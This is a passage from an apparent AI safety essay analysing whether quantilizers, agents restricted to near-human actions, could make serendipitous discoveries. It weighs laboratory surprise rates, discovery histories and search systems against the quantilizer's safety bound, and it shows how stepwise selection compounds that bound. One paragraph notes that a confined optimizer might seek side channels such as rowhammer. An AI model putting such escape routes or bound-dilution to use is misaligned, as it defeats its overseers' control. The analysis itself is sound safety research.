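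The Oxford work on penicillin fits less well with the view that ordinary experiments lead to discoveries. Few pathologists in 1939 would have committed a department to a substance that Fleming had failed to purify, and even fewer would have tried to manufacture it. So penicillin is good evidence that an agent limited to ordinary actions could have made Fleming's observation, but weaker evidence that it would have produced a drug.

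### How often laboratories are surprised

One famous case is weak evidence of how often ordinary experiments lead to discoveries. In *How scientists think*, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar describes how he tried to find out by spending a year watching scientists at work in four leading laboratories at an American university. He interviewed researchers before and after their weekly laboratory meetings, and recorded the meetings, where they presented new results and colleagues questioned them.

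In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004) analysed twelve of these meetings, four from each of three molecular biology laboratories. The meetings covered 28 research projects and 165 experiments, which had produced 417 results. Of these, 223 (53 per cent) contradicted the scientists' predictions. The table shows what happened to them next.

| What happened | Results | Share of the 223 |
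|---|---|---|
| Contradicted a prediction | 223 | 100% |
| Scientists first blamed the method | 196 | 88% |
| Scientists followed the result up | 154 | 69% |
| The result appeared again | 84 | 38% |
| Scientists then explained it by theory | 51 | 23% |

At first, scientists offered a theoretical explanation for only 27 of the unexpected results. They said in interviews that experimental errors were common, so a wrong incubation temperature was a more likely explanation than a new mechanism. They became much more willing to revise their theories once a result had recurred.

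This record supports the hopeful view in one respect, because following up a surprise is ordinary behaviour, at least in these laboratories. An agent that followed up every unexpected result would be only about 1.4 times as likely as the scientists to follow up any given one, a selection pressure of about half a bit. But this calculation treats all surprises alike, and an agent with limited time would have to choose among them.

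Students behaved similarly in a second study by Fugelsang and colleagues. Thirty-two participants judged whether a red pill caused happiness, using data on 40 imaginary patients. Sometimes they first read a plausible account of how the pill might work, and sometimes they read that no direct mechanism was known. At first, strong data moved their ratings less when the mechanism was implausible. By the fortieth patient this difference was no longer statistically significant, but with so few participants, that is only weak evidence that it had disappeared.

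Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker found surprises less often in a separate analysis of four meetings of one laboratory. They classified 70 findings as 22 expected, 18 unexpected and 30 exploratory, meaning the scientist had made no prediction. The unexpected findings were 26 per cent of the total, or 45 per cent of those with a prediction. Eight of the 18 went in the predicted direction and were unexpected only in some other way, such as a much larger effect. Even so, 12 of the 18 led someone to propose a new hypothesis.

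The laboratory counts give the share of experimental results that surprised someone. Most of those results never became discoveries, and many were probably mistakes. The counts therefore don't support the claim that 30 to 50 per cent of scientific discoveries are accidental, an estimate popular accounts often credit to Dunbar and Jonathan Fugelsang.

A newer figure, for major discoveries, is lower. *Predictable serendipity* (2026) covers more than 750 of them, including all that won Nobel prizes, and finds reports of a serendipitous moment in about one in six. That is around 125 discoveries, enough to show that penicillin was not an isolated case, but well short of half.

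None of these rates can replace the 0.2 per cent in the earlier example of 1,000 experiments. Dunbar's scientists were testing uncertain ideas about genes, viruses and parasites, so their predictions often failed. A technician who repeats a well-understood assay usually gets the expected reading. An agent confined to routine assays would see far fewer surprises than one that did the ordinary work of a research laboratory.

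How people design experiments also affects whether they make discoveries. Dunbar and Klahr report that scientists include many conditions and controls, partly to reveal unknown mechanisms and trace the source of a surprise. The control wells on the enzyme plate serve this purpose, and without them the laboratory would not have had its surprising reading.

### Kinds of lucky discovery

The chemist Royston Roberts distinguished true serendipity, in which someone accidentally finds a thing they were not looking for, from pseudoserendipity, in which they accidentally find a thing they were looking for. Charles Goodyear's discovery of vulcanized rubber was pseudoserendipity. He had spent a decade trying to make rubber withstand heat when he let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove, which gave him the product he wanted.

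Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, also asks whether the researcher was looking for anything in particular. He started from the papers of the sociologist Robert Merton, who had collected stories of lucky discoveries for decades, and identified four types of serendipity.

| Type | What the researcher was after | What came of it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | The solution to one problem | The solution to another | Buchner wanted proteins from bacteria for immunization and found that yeast extract ferments sugar without living cells |
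| Mertonian | The solution to a problem | That solution, by an unexpected route | Goodyear's rubber |
| Bushian | Nothing specific | The solution to an existing problem | Fahlberg was studying the general properties of sugar and noticed a sweet taste on his hands, which was saccharin |
| Stephanian | Nothing specific | An answer to a question nobody had yet asked | Bénédictus dropped a glass flask that cracked without shattering, which later led to safety glass |

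The type of discovery matters for a quantilizer, and a Mertonian discovery suits it well. Suppose its utility function rewards only heat-resistant rubber. The scorched sample on the stove raises the expected value of further work with sulphur, so the agent has a reason to continue.

A quantilizer may have no reason to pursue a Walpolian discovery, which solves a problem other than the one being studied. Pfizer was developing sildenafil for angina when trials showed that the drug could treat erectile dysfunction, and the company sold it for that purpose as Viagra. An agent rewarded only for relieving angina could have recorded the same effect, but exploring it further would have scored badly. Some humans would have explored it anyway, but the quantilizer would have excluded that option because it ranked too low. Either a person has to read the agent's results and notice their other uses, or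 the designers have to reward useful findings of every kind, which requires the agent to judge what might be useful.

Yaqub also names four ways serendipity comes about: through theory, an alert observer, error or a network of people. Several discoveries began with an error. Louis Daguerre stored some failed photographic plates in a cabinet, and vapour from spilled mercury brought out an image on one of them. Goodyear was careless with a stove, Fahlberg had not washed his hands, and Fleming had left old plates lying about.

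Human technicians make such mistakes, and a faithful imitator would make them too. A quantilizer that ranks actions by the quality of the data they produce would select against these mistakes, for example by clearing the bench before the holiday. In the earlier example, a preference for clean, predictable data halved the anomaly rate.

According to Carleton University's *species of serendipity*, the molecular biologist Max Delbrück proposed a principle of "limited sloppiness", which holds that researchers should be careless enough to let unexpected things happen but careful enough to reproduce them. A designer could try to apply this principle by giving the agent some freedom to vary its procedures. But the habits that led to the discovery of saccharin included eating with chemicals on one's hands, and few designers would want an agent to take that kind of risk.

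### What more experiments would bring

An agent with a low anomaly rate can compensate by running more experiments, none of which needs to be unusual. Paul Ehrlich's drug Salvarsan, one of Yaqub's examples, was the 606th preparation in its series, and each of the previous 605 had gone through its own experiments. A reader of the essay *Randomness in Science* commented that search programs find many of their strange solutions by being thorough, where a human would have grown bored and moved on.

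The next table gives the totals for different numbers of experiments. It uses the technicians' anomaly rate of 0.2 per cent and assumes that one ordinary experiment in 100,000 causes an accident that the utility function leaves out. It also assumes that the experiments are separate, so one choice doesn't affect the next. The last column applies the safety bound to each experiment.

| Experiments | Expected anomalies | Chance of at least one | Expected accidents, human choices | Ceiling on expected accidents, q = 0.01 |
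|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 18% | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 20 | Over 99.9% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | Over 99.9% | 10 | 1,000 |

A laboratory that runs 100 experiments will probably see no anomalies, but if it ran a million experiments chosen in the same way, it could expect 2,000. A technician who runs 1,000 experiments a year would need a thousand years to run a million, while a thousand agents working at the same pace would need one year.

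Accidents increase in proportion to the number of experiments, because the safety bound applies to each choice separately and doesn't limit how many choices are made. This matters most for rare disasters. A disaster that happens once in a billion ordinary experiments is a negligible risk over 100 experiments. Over a million, its probability is about one in 1,000, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that to as much as one in ten.

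Still, running many ordinary experiments compares well with selecting among them as a way to find anomalies. In the earlier example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that favoured anomalies found an anomaly in 10 per cent of its experiments, so it would need 20,000 experiments to find 2,000. If all the accidents happen in the volatile experiments it selects, it would cause 20 accidents on average, compared with 10 from the technicians' million experiments. Selection can raise the rates of anomalies and accidents by a factor of at most 1/q each. In the worst case, the accident rate rises by that full factor, so an agent that selects causes at least as much harm per anomaly as one that imitates people.

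The worst case may be far from the truth. If accidents are equally likely in every experiment, the selective agent should expect only 0.2 accidents, a fiftieth of the imitator's total. Which agent is safer depends on whether the experiments that produce anomalies are also the dangerous ones. The imitator also has to pay for 50 times as many experiments.

Repetition also weakens the case for volume. Suppose the laboratory spreads its million runs evenly over the 1,000 different experiments it can do, at 1,000 runs each. The ten volatile experiments then produce about 100 anomalies each, or half of the total, and these may all have the same few causes. The other 990 produce about one each on average, and more than a third of them produce none. Only about 640 different experiments therefore yield any anomaly. After several million runs, nearly all 1,000 will have yielded one, and further anomalies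 will seldom be new findings.

Real research may have the same problem. *Randomness in Science* quotes a study of millions of biomedical articles by Andrey Rzhetsky and colleagues, which found that scientists mostly explore the neighbourhood of molecules already known to be important. Rzhetsky and colleagues concluded that mature fields would advance faster with more risk and less redundant experimentation. An agent that imitates these scientists would inherit their caution, and running it a thousand times as often would only explore the same neighbourhood more thoroughly.

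Ordinary experiments can lead to discoveries when the instrument is new. *Predictable serendipity* traces discoveries commonly called serendipitous to the first use of a powerful new tool, such as the discharge tube that revealed X-rays or an improved microscope that revealed cells. Other researchers with the same tool could have made the same discovery, which suggests that the discoverer's actions were ordinary, given the tool. It also means that a hundred experiments with a new instrument may be worth more than a million with an old one. An agent could run those hundred experiments just as a technician would, as long as someone had given it the instrument and its designers could estimate what technicians would do with it.

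### Stories chosen in hindsight

The spoiled plates that led to nothing must vastly outnumber Fleming's, but people remember his because it led to penicillin. A collection of discovery stories can show how often discoveries began with an accident, but a designer needs to know how often ordinary experiments end in a discovery.

These two numbers can differ enormously. Nobody knows how many experiments scientists have run. If the total is 100 million, the 125 or so major discoveries with a serendipitous moment work out to one per 800,000 experiments, and an agent running a million could expect about one. If the total is 10 billion, the rate is one in 80 million, and the agent would probably find nothing of that importance.

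The stories are often unreliable. Yaqub reports that Merton thought many of them exaggerated, understated or apocryphal. Merton wrote reminders in the margins to check whether they were authentic, but in most cases he never satisfied himself. Yaqub wanted to sort the stories into types, so he required only that his examples be plausible. That standard is reasonable for a typology, but it means his collection can't be used to estimate how often ordinary experiments lead to discoveries.

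Even the scientists involved can forget how a discovery happened. Dunbar found that they often could not recall the steps by which they had developed an idea, and that after meetings they rarely remembered the analogies they had just used. He also cites historians who doubt that the solar system helped Ernest Rutherford to his model of the atom, or that a snake led August Kekulé to the structure of benzene. In his 1929 paper, Fleming wrote only that he had set plates aside and examined them from time to time. The holiday and many of the story's other details come from later accounts.

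Dunbar's recordings partly answer the objection, because he started them before anyone knew what the projects would produce. Of the four projects he chose to follow in one laboratory, two led to discoveries, one failed and one made little progress during the study. He recorded one of the discoveries as it happened, during a meeting. The count of 417 results likewise includes dull and mistaken results as well as important ones.

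But Dunbar chose laboratories with outstanding records, and he and Baker studied one of them more closely because it had obtained many unexpected findings. An average laboratory might see fewer surprises and would probably make less use of them. Dunbar's work shows that surprises are common in good research and that scientists use them, but it doesn't measure how likely a routine experiment by an artificial agent is to lead to something important.

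Looking back at serendipitous discoveries also hides harmful surprises, because Yaqub uses "serendipity" only for discoveries that are both unexpected and beneficial. In one of his examples, a 1943 explosion exposed soldiers to mustard gas, and investigators noticed that the soldiers' white blood cell counts were falling, which suggested a treatment for certain cancers. If nobody had made that connection, the explosion would be remembered only as a disaster. An agent that runs a million ordinary experiments will also produce harmful surprises, and a collection of lucky discoveries can't show how many to expect.

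## The case that choosing which anomaly to pursue is optimization

At the technicians' anomaly rate, a million routine experiments leave an agent with about 2,000 anomalies, more than it can investigate. Collecting these observations doesn't weaken the safety bound, but the agent still has to choose which anomaly to spend the next month on. On the opposing view, the agent makes the discovery by choosing well. Most anomalies are errors, so an agent that pursues them at random will waste nearly every month. An agent that reliably picks the right one must be selecting very strongly, however ordinary its experiments look.

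### Plenty of anomalies, many of them errors

Physicists have measured Newton's constant, which sets the strength of gravity, for over two hundred years, and their results still disagree. Bailey (2018), in *Why outliers are good for science*, compares them with the official 2014 value. If the reported uncertainties followed a bell curve, about 5 per cent of the differences would exceed two standard deviations, and fewer than one in a million would exceed five. The actual shares are 35 and 17 per cent. One result, from Germany's national metrology institute in 1996, differs from the official value by 65 standard deviations. Physicists needed eight years to find the probable cause, an overlooked variation in the electrical properties of a new component.

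Newton's constant is an extreme case, but Bailey also draws on a study of 40,526 measurements of 3,228 quantities, in fields from medicine to particle physics. The chance that two measurements of the same quantity differ by more than five standard deviations is rarely below 1 per cent and can be above 10 per cent. Particle physicists require at least five standard deviations to claim a discovery. Discrepancies of that size are far too common for an agent to pursue them all.

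Most of Bailey's examples have mundane explanations. The US standards laboratory reported many nuclear lifetimes that other laboratories could not match, until someone noticed that a ring in its equipment had been slipping for decades. Bad cables led to a report that neutrinos travelled faster than light. The same US laboratory also brought in a new team to check every part of an experiment whose value for Planck's constant disagreed with other results. The team never found the reason, and later measurements came out normal.

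Bailey chose these cases to illustrate error, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all anomalies are errors. They are consistent with how the scientists Dunbar studied usually reacted, which was to blame the method first.

Bailey also warns that a lack of anomalies can be a bad sign. Measurements made with the same type of instrument under similar conditions seldom disagree by much, because they share the same biases. For years, Robert Millikan and his students published consistent values for the charge of the electron, all slightly wrong because Millikan had used an inaccurate figure for the viscosity of air. Nobody noticed the error until other physicists measured the charge using X-rays. A thousand copies of one agent, all imitating the same technicians on the same equipment, could agree in the same way. They would then see fewer anomalies than a thousand independent laboratories,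 and would miss some errors the laboratories would catch.

### An excess that others let go

Among so many errors, scientists can easily overlook a real effect. The cosmic microwave background is faint radiation that fills the universe and dates from its hot early stage. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of Bell Laboratories won a Nobel prize for discovering it, but others had already detected it. The table draws on Wilson's Nobel lecture, *The Cosmic Microwave Background Radiation* (1978), and *The Discovery of the CMB*, a history that includes the near misses. Temperatures are in kelvin, or degrees above absolute zero.

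| Year | Who | What they found | What they made of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Andrew McKellar | 2.3 K, from molecules in interstellar gas | He doubted that the temperature meant much |
| 1955 | Émile Le Roux | 3 ± 2 K at a wavelength of 33 cm | He reported it, but nobody saw its significance |
| 1957 | Tigran Shmaonov | 4 ± 3 K at 3.2 cm | He published it and then left astronomy |
| 1959 | DeGrasse, Hogg, Ohm and Scovil | A receiver about 3 K too warm, at 5.3 cm | They attributed too much noise to known parts |
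| 1961 | Edward Ohm | A receiver 3.3 K too warm, at 11 cm | The excess was smaller than his margin of error |
| 1965 | Penzias and Wilson | 3.4 ± 1 K at 7.35 cm | They spent about a year trying to explain it |

Le Roux and Shmaonov had little reason to trust their figures. If their margins of error were standard deviations, a sky with no background radiation would give a reading as high as Le Roux's one time in fifteen and as high as Shmaonov's one time in eleven. *The Discovery of the CMB* suggests that the margins were so wide because both men thought the excess came from a fault in their equipment.

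According to *Cosmology* (2026), Shmaonov also noted that the radiation was the same in every direction and at all times, but he published in a journal of instruments and methods. *Nearly forgotten results in development of physical cosmology* (2025) recounts that he asked his supervisor, Semyon Khaikin, what the result might mean. Khaikin had no explanation but advised him to publish because the result might be very important. The paper argues that Khaikin probably knew that the physicist George Gamow's theory of a hot early universe predicted such radiation. Soviet ideologists condemned that theory, and Khaikin had already lost university posts over similar accusations. If this is right, Khaikin could recognize a promising anomaly, and the difficulty was in pursuing it safely.

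Ohm measured a noise temperature of 22.2 ± 2.2 K for the whole receiver, an excess of 3.3 K over the sum of his estimates for its parts. Those estimates were uncertain too, and their total could have been as high as 21.9 K. Ohm concluded that the true figure lay where the two ranges overlapped. NASA's *Big Hiss Missed by Others* adds that he assumed the excess came from the antenna itself. Three years later, two Soviet theorists who were looking for evidence of the radiation read his paper. They thought he had attributed the excess to the atmosphere, and concluded that the temperature of the universe was close to zero. *The exploration of the unknown* (2009) attributes their misunderstanding to a mistranslation.

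Penzias and Wilson took over the antenna Ohm had used and improved on his method of measurement by adding a reference source cooled by liquid helium. They could switch their receiver between the antenna and this source to separate the antenna's noise from the receiver's. They expected about 3.3 K from the antenna and found about 7.5 K. Wilson wanted to measure a faint halo of radio emission around the galaxy, and he couldn't do that until they understood the excess.

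Penzias and Wilson measured the atmosphere's contribution to the noise and pointed the antenna at New York City to check for man-made sources. They removed a pair of pigeons, cleaned up the droppings and put aluminium tape over the riveted joints. The noise changed little, and for part of the year they worked on measurements that it didn't affect. Then Penzias mentioned it to the physicist Bernard Burke during a conversation about something else. Burke had heard of theoretical work at Princeton that predicted such radiation, and within months the two groups had agreed to publish side by side.

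This history provides much of the evidence for the opposing view, because several groups observed the excess and only one pursued it to the end. An agent that pursued it every time would do so about six times as often as the groups in the table did, which is a selection pressure of about 2.6 bits. However, six cases are too few to establish a rate, and they were identified in hindsight, because nobody has listed the astronomers who saw a similar excess and rightly blamed a bad joint.

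But Penzias and Wilson pursued this anomaly because it interfered with an experiment they wanted to do, not because they saw its promise and picked it out of a thousand. An agent with the same aim would have had the same reason to pursue it. Their tests were ordinary troubleshooting. Even the decisive step was a remark to a colleague, a type of action that both quantilizers in the earlier laboratory example dropped because it scored too low. An agent would have faced a much harder choice in 1961 if it had to pick out Ohm's excess from all the unexplained noise that engineers had recorded.

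### Counting the selection

Suppose a laboratory has recorded 1,000 anomalies. Technicians would pursue each equally often, and exactly one leads to an important discovery. The agent's utility function correctly ranks that one first.

| The agent draws from | Selection pressure | Ceiling on hidden cost, relative to technicians | Chance of pursuing the important anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 anomalies | 0 bits | 1 time | 0.1% |
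| The best tenth | 3.3 bits | 10 times | 1% |
| The best hundredth | 6.6 bits | 100 times | 10% |
| The single best | 10 bits | 1,000 times | 100% |

The chance of success and the ceiling rise together, and by the outcome bound no cleverer rule can raise the first without the second. Making the discovery nearly certain requires a q of about 0.001, and the quantilizer then always takes the top-ranked anomaly, as a maximizer with the same list would. Each extra bit doubles the chance of the discovery, so designers will always be tempted to allow one more.

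The table assumes that the agent can tell which anomaly matters. Suppose it can identify the best hundred but ranks them no better than chance. Drawing at random from the best tenth still gives a 1 per cent chance of pursuing the important anomaly, and always taking the top-ranked one now gives the same chance. The last 6.6 bits of selection therefore don't improve the agent's chance of success, but they raise the ceiling from 10 times to 1,000 times. Strong selection is worth the higher ceiling only if the agent can judge anomalies as finely as it selects among them.

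The table also assumes that technicians have no preferences among the anomalies. If one in twenty would choose the important one, the agent could choose it every time with 4.3 bits of selection and a ceiling of 20. But if technicians regard it as an obvious fault and only one in 100,000 would spend a month on it, choosing it every time takes 16.6 bits. The selection needed to pursue an anomaly therefore depends on what share of people would have pursued it anyway, and is highest for the anomalies that experts dismiss.

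Experiments can reduce the number of anomalies to choose from. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 anomalies are slips that disappear when a technician repeats the run. After a round of repeats, only 100 remain. If technicians would then be equally likely to pursue any of those, singling out the important one takes 6.6 bits of optimization instead of 10. The other 3.3 bits come from observations, which don't count toward the optimization.

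Real repeats may help much less. In the laboratories that Dunbar recorded, just over half of the unexpected results that scientists followed up appeared again. If every repeat had been equally informative, this check would have saved less than one bit. The results that reappear also include systematic errors, such as the slipping ring in Bailey's example, which more repeats on the same equipment would not expose. Separating these errors from real effects can take years, so the agent would still have to choose which results to spend that time on.

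### The quantilizer as an optimizer with a short output

The claim that selection is optimization can also be made more generally. Up to a small constant, a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ does as well as a perfect optimizer that must describe its chosen strategy in n bits. On this view, the quantilizer is an ordinary optimizer with limited communication with the world. Safety researchers had already considered controlling an AI system by restricting what it can send and receive, and were not satisfied with the idea, so quantilizing would add little to it.

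An optimizer can match a quantilizer with a short output. Take q = 1/1,024, or ten bits, and suppose the optimizer and the people carrying out its instructions share a long numbered list of strategies drawn at random from the base distribution. About one entry in 1,024 belongs to the top fraction that the quantilizer would draw from, and the chance that none of the first 8,192 entries does is about one in 3,000. The optimizer can therefore almost always find an entry as good as the quantilizer's choice, and it needs only 13 bits to give the entry's number. Best-of-n sampling works in much the same way, since picking the best of 1,024 samples means sending a ten-bit number.

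The converse assumes that the base distribution gives every strategy with an n-bit description a probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾, for some fixed c. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ can then draw only the best of these strategies or something at least as good, so it matches the optimizer using c extra bits. The assumption holds, for example, if the base distribution consists of random bits that a computer runs as a program, because a random string begins with any given n-bit program with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

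It does not hold in general if the base distribution is human behaviour. Some short programs describe things that no human would do, and a quantilizer over human actions can't do those things at any value of q. For such an agent, the natural length of a description is log2(1/γ(a)) bits, so rarer actions have longer descriptions. In the earlier laboratory table, asking a senior colleague takes 2.3 bits and cancelling everyone's bookings takes about 10. Building an unrestricted optimizer, which one technician in a million might do, takes about 20.

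The effect of a given number of bits therefore depends on the base distribution. Suppose people steer a humanoid robot with a joystick to make coffee, and succeed about half the time. A quantilizer that draws from the best quarter of their attempts uses two bits of selection, and would always make the coffee if it could tell good attempts from bad ones. A superintelligence limited to two bits could only choose among four human attempts, and would fail the one time in sixteen when all four were bad. If the base distribution were random motor commands instead, almost every sample would leave the robot twitching on the floor. The agent would need an extremely small q to make any coffee, so its safety bound would be very weak.

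The equivalence also covers only outputs through the intended channel. A powerful optimizer confined to two bits might look for another way to influence the world, such as rowhammer, which alters data in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. A program that samples human attempts and ranks them may be much less likely to do this, even if its intended outputs look the same.

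On this account, choosing among 1,000 equally popular anomalies is a ten-bit message, which agrees with the earlier count. The choice is still optimization, but the agent can only pick one of 1,000 investigations that technicians might have begun themselves. It therefore can't necessarily do everything a ten-bit optimizer could do with an unrestricted list of programs.

### Improbable combinations in published science

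If good choices of what to pursue are rare, important research should look improbable compared with the rest of science. Shi and Evans (2019), in *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise*, tested a version of this idea on about 19.9 million biomedical articles, 541,000 physics articles and 6.5 million US patents. They treated each article as a combination of contents (the standard keywords or subject codes for its methods, materials and problems) and a combination of contexts (the journals and conferences it cited).

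Their model learns how likely each keyword is to belong to each of many hidden topics. For a combination h, let θ_id be the probability that keyword i belongs to topic d. The novelty of h is

novelty(h) = −log Σ_d Π_i θ_id

The product is large for a topic that all the keywords probably belong to, so keywords that usually go together have low novelty. With just two topics, take two keywords that each belong to the first topic with probability 0.9. Adding the products for the two topics gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, or a novelty of 0.3 bits. If the second keyword instead belongs to the other topic with probability 0.9, the sum falls to 0.18 and the novelty rises to 2.5 bits. The model also uses each keyword's popularity to predict what scientists will publish, but the novelty score leaves popularity out. Two obscure keywords in a usual pairing therefore score low, while common keywords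 from distant fields score high, as *The Innovation Recognition Paradox* (2026) explains for a later version of the measure.

Most research was highly predictable. Using data from previous years, the model could distinguish a combination of contents that scientists later published from a random one at least 95 per cent of the time in all three collections. Shi and Evans conclude that researchers tend to stay close to existing work, which agrees with the biomedical study by Rzhetsky and colleagues.

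Improbable articles were more likely to be highly cited. Shi and Evans call an article a hit if it is among the 10 per cent most cited of its year. In biomedicine, articles with the most novel contents were twice as likely as a random article to be hits, and those with the most novel contexts were four times as likely. Articles that were extreme in both were about five times as likely, so nearly half of them were hits. This seems to be the basis for the abstract's claim that improbability predicts "up to 50%" of the likelihood of outsized success. The claim does not mean that surprise explains half of all successes. The most novel patents were only twice as likely to be hits.

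*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) later reported the association in a peer-reviewed journal. It also found that surprising work tends to come from outsiders who solve problems in a distant discipline. In the 2019 biomedical data, articles whose authors went furthest from their own fields were 3.5 times as likely as a random article to be hits.

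Their improbability comes mainly from what researchers choose to do. A chemist who takes a method to a medical journal has made an unusual choice, and a quantilizer imitating chemists would rarely make it. But published keywords can also reflect what researchers happened to observe. An article on penicillin might combine a mould with staphylococci because a spore landed on a plate, even if nobody chose an unusual experiment. The score can't distinguish unusual choices from unusual observations, so it is weaker evidence for the opposing view than it first appears.

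The evidence also covers only published work. Researchers who tried strange combinations and got nowhere mostly left no article to count, so the true return on improbable choices could be well below five times. Even if it is five, an agent that worked only on the most novel combinations would get five times as many hits while using 6.6 bits of selection and raising its ceiling on expected harm to 100 times the baseline, assuming that the most novel group is the top hundredth of all articles.

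A choice that is improbable now can become probable later. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) uses a related model to measure how far an article's surprise falls in the two years after publication, to find work that began as strange and became normal. Pursuing such an idea late takes much less selection than pursuing it early, because by then many people are doing it. If designers keep the base distribution up to date, a cautious quantilizer can join a new line of research soon after humans have made it ordinary, but it will seldom start one.

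### Systems that search for surprise

Some AI systems already choose their research by how surprising they expect the results to be. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that receives a dataset but no research question. Language-model agents propose a hypothesis, write and run code to test it on existing data, and use the results to propose further hypotheses. The system does no laboratory experiments.

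The system's reward is Bayesian surprise, which measures how far evidence moves a belief. Before the test, the system queries a language model 30 times on whether the hypothesis is true. It repeats the 30 queries with the results included, then pools both sets of answers. A result counts as surprising if the average belief crosses 0.5. Suppose the model answers "true" 24 times before the test. With the starting assumption that either answer is equally likely, the average belief is 25/32, or 0.78. If the model answers "true" only 3 times with the results included, the average falls to 28/62, or 0.45, and the system records a surprise. With 9 "true" answers, it falls only to 0.55 and the system gets no reward.

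The system arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each one grows out of earlier findings, and uses Monte Carlo tree search to decide where to look next. Each branch's score combines the share of surprises found there so far with a bonus for having had few visits. The system extends the highest-scoring branch and then updates the scores. This is selecting anomalies in the opposing view's sense, because one surprising result makes the system more likely to investigate neighbouring hypotheses, and no base distribution of human choices limits how far it goes.

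Agarwal and colleagues tested the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses for each. Using GPT-4o, the system found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than other search methods, including one that drew hypotheses independently. By the outcome bound, a quantilizer could in principle achieve a 29 per cent increase with less than half a bit of selection per choice. Even independent sampling found many surprises, so this kind of anomaly is easy to find.

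Three people with advanced degrees in science or engineering rated each of more than 500 hypotheses. They agreed that 67 per cent of those chosen by Bayesian surprise were surprising. When the system was instead rewarded for hypotheses that the language model directly judged surprising, interesting or useful, the figures were 11, 15 and 21 per cent respectively. Faulty analysis seems to have caused few of the surprises, at least on one dataset, where a check of 175 hypotheses found that about 98 per cent of the experiments and of the programs were valid. That check couldn't reveal errors in the original data, and a system that ran its own instruments would face many more errors of the kind Bailey describes.

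In February 2026 the project published a revision that selects more strongly. The reward now grows with the size of the change in belief instead of being all or nothing, and the search follows promising chains of hypotheses deeper. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the earlier version produced wide, shallow trees and often failed to prioritize valuable hypotheses deep within them.

The experts' ratings of how interesting and useful the hypotheses were matter more for the choice of what to pursue. These ratings were about the same whichever reward the system had used. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages were between 0.73 and 0.76 for interest and between 0.78 and 0.80 for usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to how subjective such ratings are. Whatever the reason, searching for surprise gave the experts many more surprising results without giving them more useful ones. In the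 example of 1,000 anomalies, such a system would lengthen the list but leave most of the ten bits of selection still to be done.

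## How selection adds up over a research programme

Picking the one important anomaly out of 1,000 takes about ten bits of selection, but a discovery seldom depends on a single choice. Turning Fleming's spoiled plate into a usable drug took more than a decade of decisions about what to keep, test, purify and abandon. A mild quantilizer can make a discovery somewhat more often than people do if the discovery needs only one good choice and a lot of luck. But when a discovery needs a long run of good choices, the agent has to select at each one, and the total amount of selection depends on how its designers apply the quantilizing rule.

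### Once per decision or once per plan

A stepwise quantilizer applies the rule afresh at every decision, so each choice can be up to 1/q times as likely as it is for a human. Since the observations cancel, the ratio for a whole history is the product of the ratios for its choices. Over T decisions it can reach

(1/q)^T

With q = 0.1, ten decisions allow a factor of ten billion. In bits, each decision costs 3.3 and all ten cost 33.

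A whole-plan quantilizer chooses only once, from complete plans that each specify what to do after every possible observation. The base distribution gives the chance that a human would follow each plan. The quantilizer draws one plan from the top fraction q and follows it to the end. By the outcome bound, no history becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is for a human, however many decisions it contains. With q = 0.1, the limit is a factor of ten, even after ten decisions.

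### Five decisions

Suppose the laboratory investigates the failed control well and faces five decisions over the next month: which bottle of solvent to keep, how long to watch the reaction, which instrument to book, which second enzyme to try, and whether to ask the supplier how it made the batch. At each decision, one researcher in ten makes the choice that turns out to help, and each researcher's five choices are independent. Identifying the contaminant requires all five helpful choices, so a human researcher succeeds once in 100,000 tries.

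Suppose also that each helpful choice adds one point to the agent's utility. The helpful choice is then exactly the top tenth of human behaviour at every decision, so a stepwise agent with q = 0.1 always makes it. A whole-plan agent ranks complete plans by how many helpful choices they contain. Plans with two or more helpful choices make up about 8 per cent of human plans, so the top tenth consists of these and a few plans with only one.

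| | Researchers | Whole-plan, q = 0.1 | Stepwise, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a given helpful choice | 10% | 38% | 100% |
| Average number of helpful choices | 0.5 | 1.9 | 5 |
| Makes all five | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Every time |
| Ceiling on hidden cost, relative to researchers | 1 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Selection pressure | 0 bits | 3.3 bits | 16.6 bits |

A supervisor who checked the stepwise agent's decisions one at a time would find nothing odd, because one colleague in ten would have made each of them. But only one researcher in 100,000 would have made all of them over the month.

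The whole-plan agent is safer largely because it usually fails. To identify the contaminant every time, it would need a q of 0.00001, which would raise its ceiling to 100,000, the same as the stepwise agent's. The stepwise rule only makes that ceiling harder to see, because the designers set q to 0.1 and may think of ten as their ceiling.

They could make the stepwise agent as safe as the other agent by spreading the allowance over the month. Dividing 3.3 bits among five decisions gives 0.66 bits each, which means a q of about 0.63. The agent would then make each helpful choice 16 per cent of the time, and all five helpful choices once in 10,000 tries. If the same allowance were spread over a hundred decisions, the agent would be at most 2.3 per cent more likely than a human to take any given action, which is very nearly imitation.

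Designers still have a practical reason to prefer stepwise selection. Suppose they use best-of-n and draw ten human-like samples at each decision. The samples include the helpful choice 65 per cent of the time, so the agent makes all five helpful choices about 12 per cent of the time, using 50 samples in total. Sampling complete plans would take about 12,500 samples to do as well.

They might also welcome the departure from human plans. An agent meant to cure cancer has to do something no human has yet managed, so a plan from the top hundredth of human plans is unlikely to be enough. A hundred decisions, each from the top hundredth of human choices, could lead somewhere new. Perhaps moderation at each step would keep the whole sequence tolerable, but the safety bound gives no reason to expect that, because its ceiling for such a sequence is 10²⁰⁰.

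### When the factors multiply

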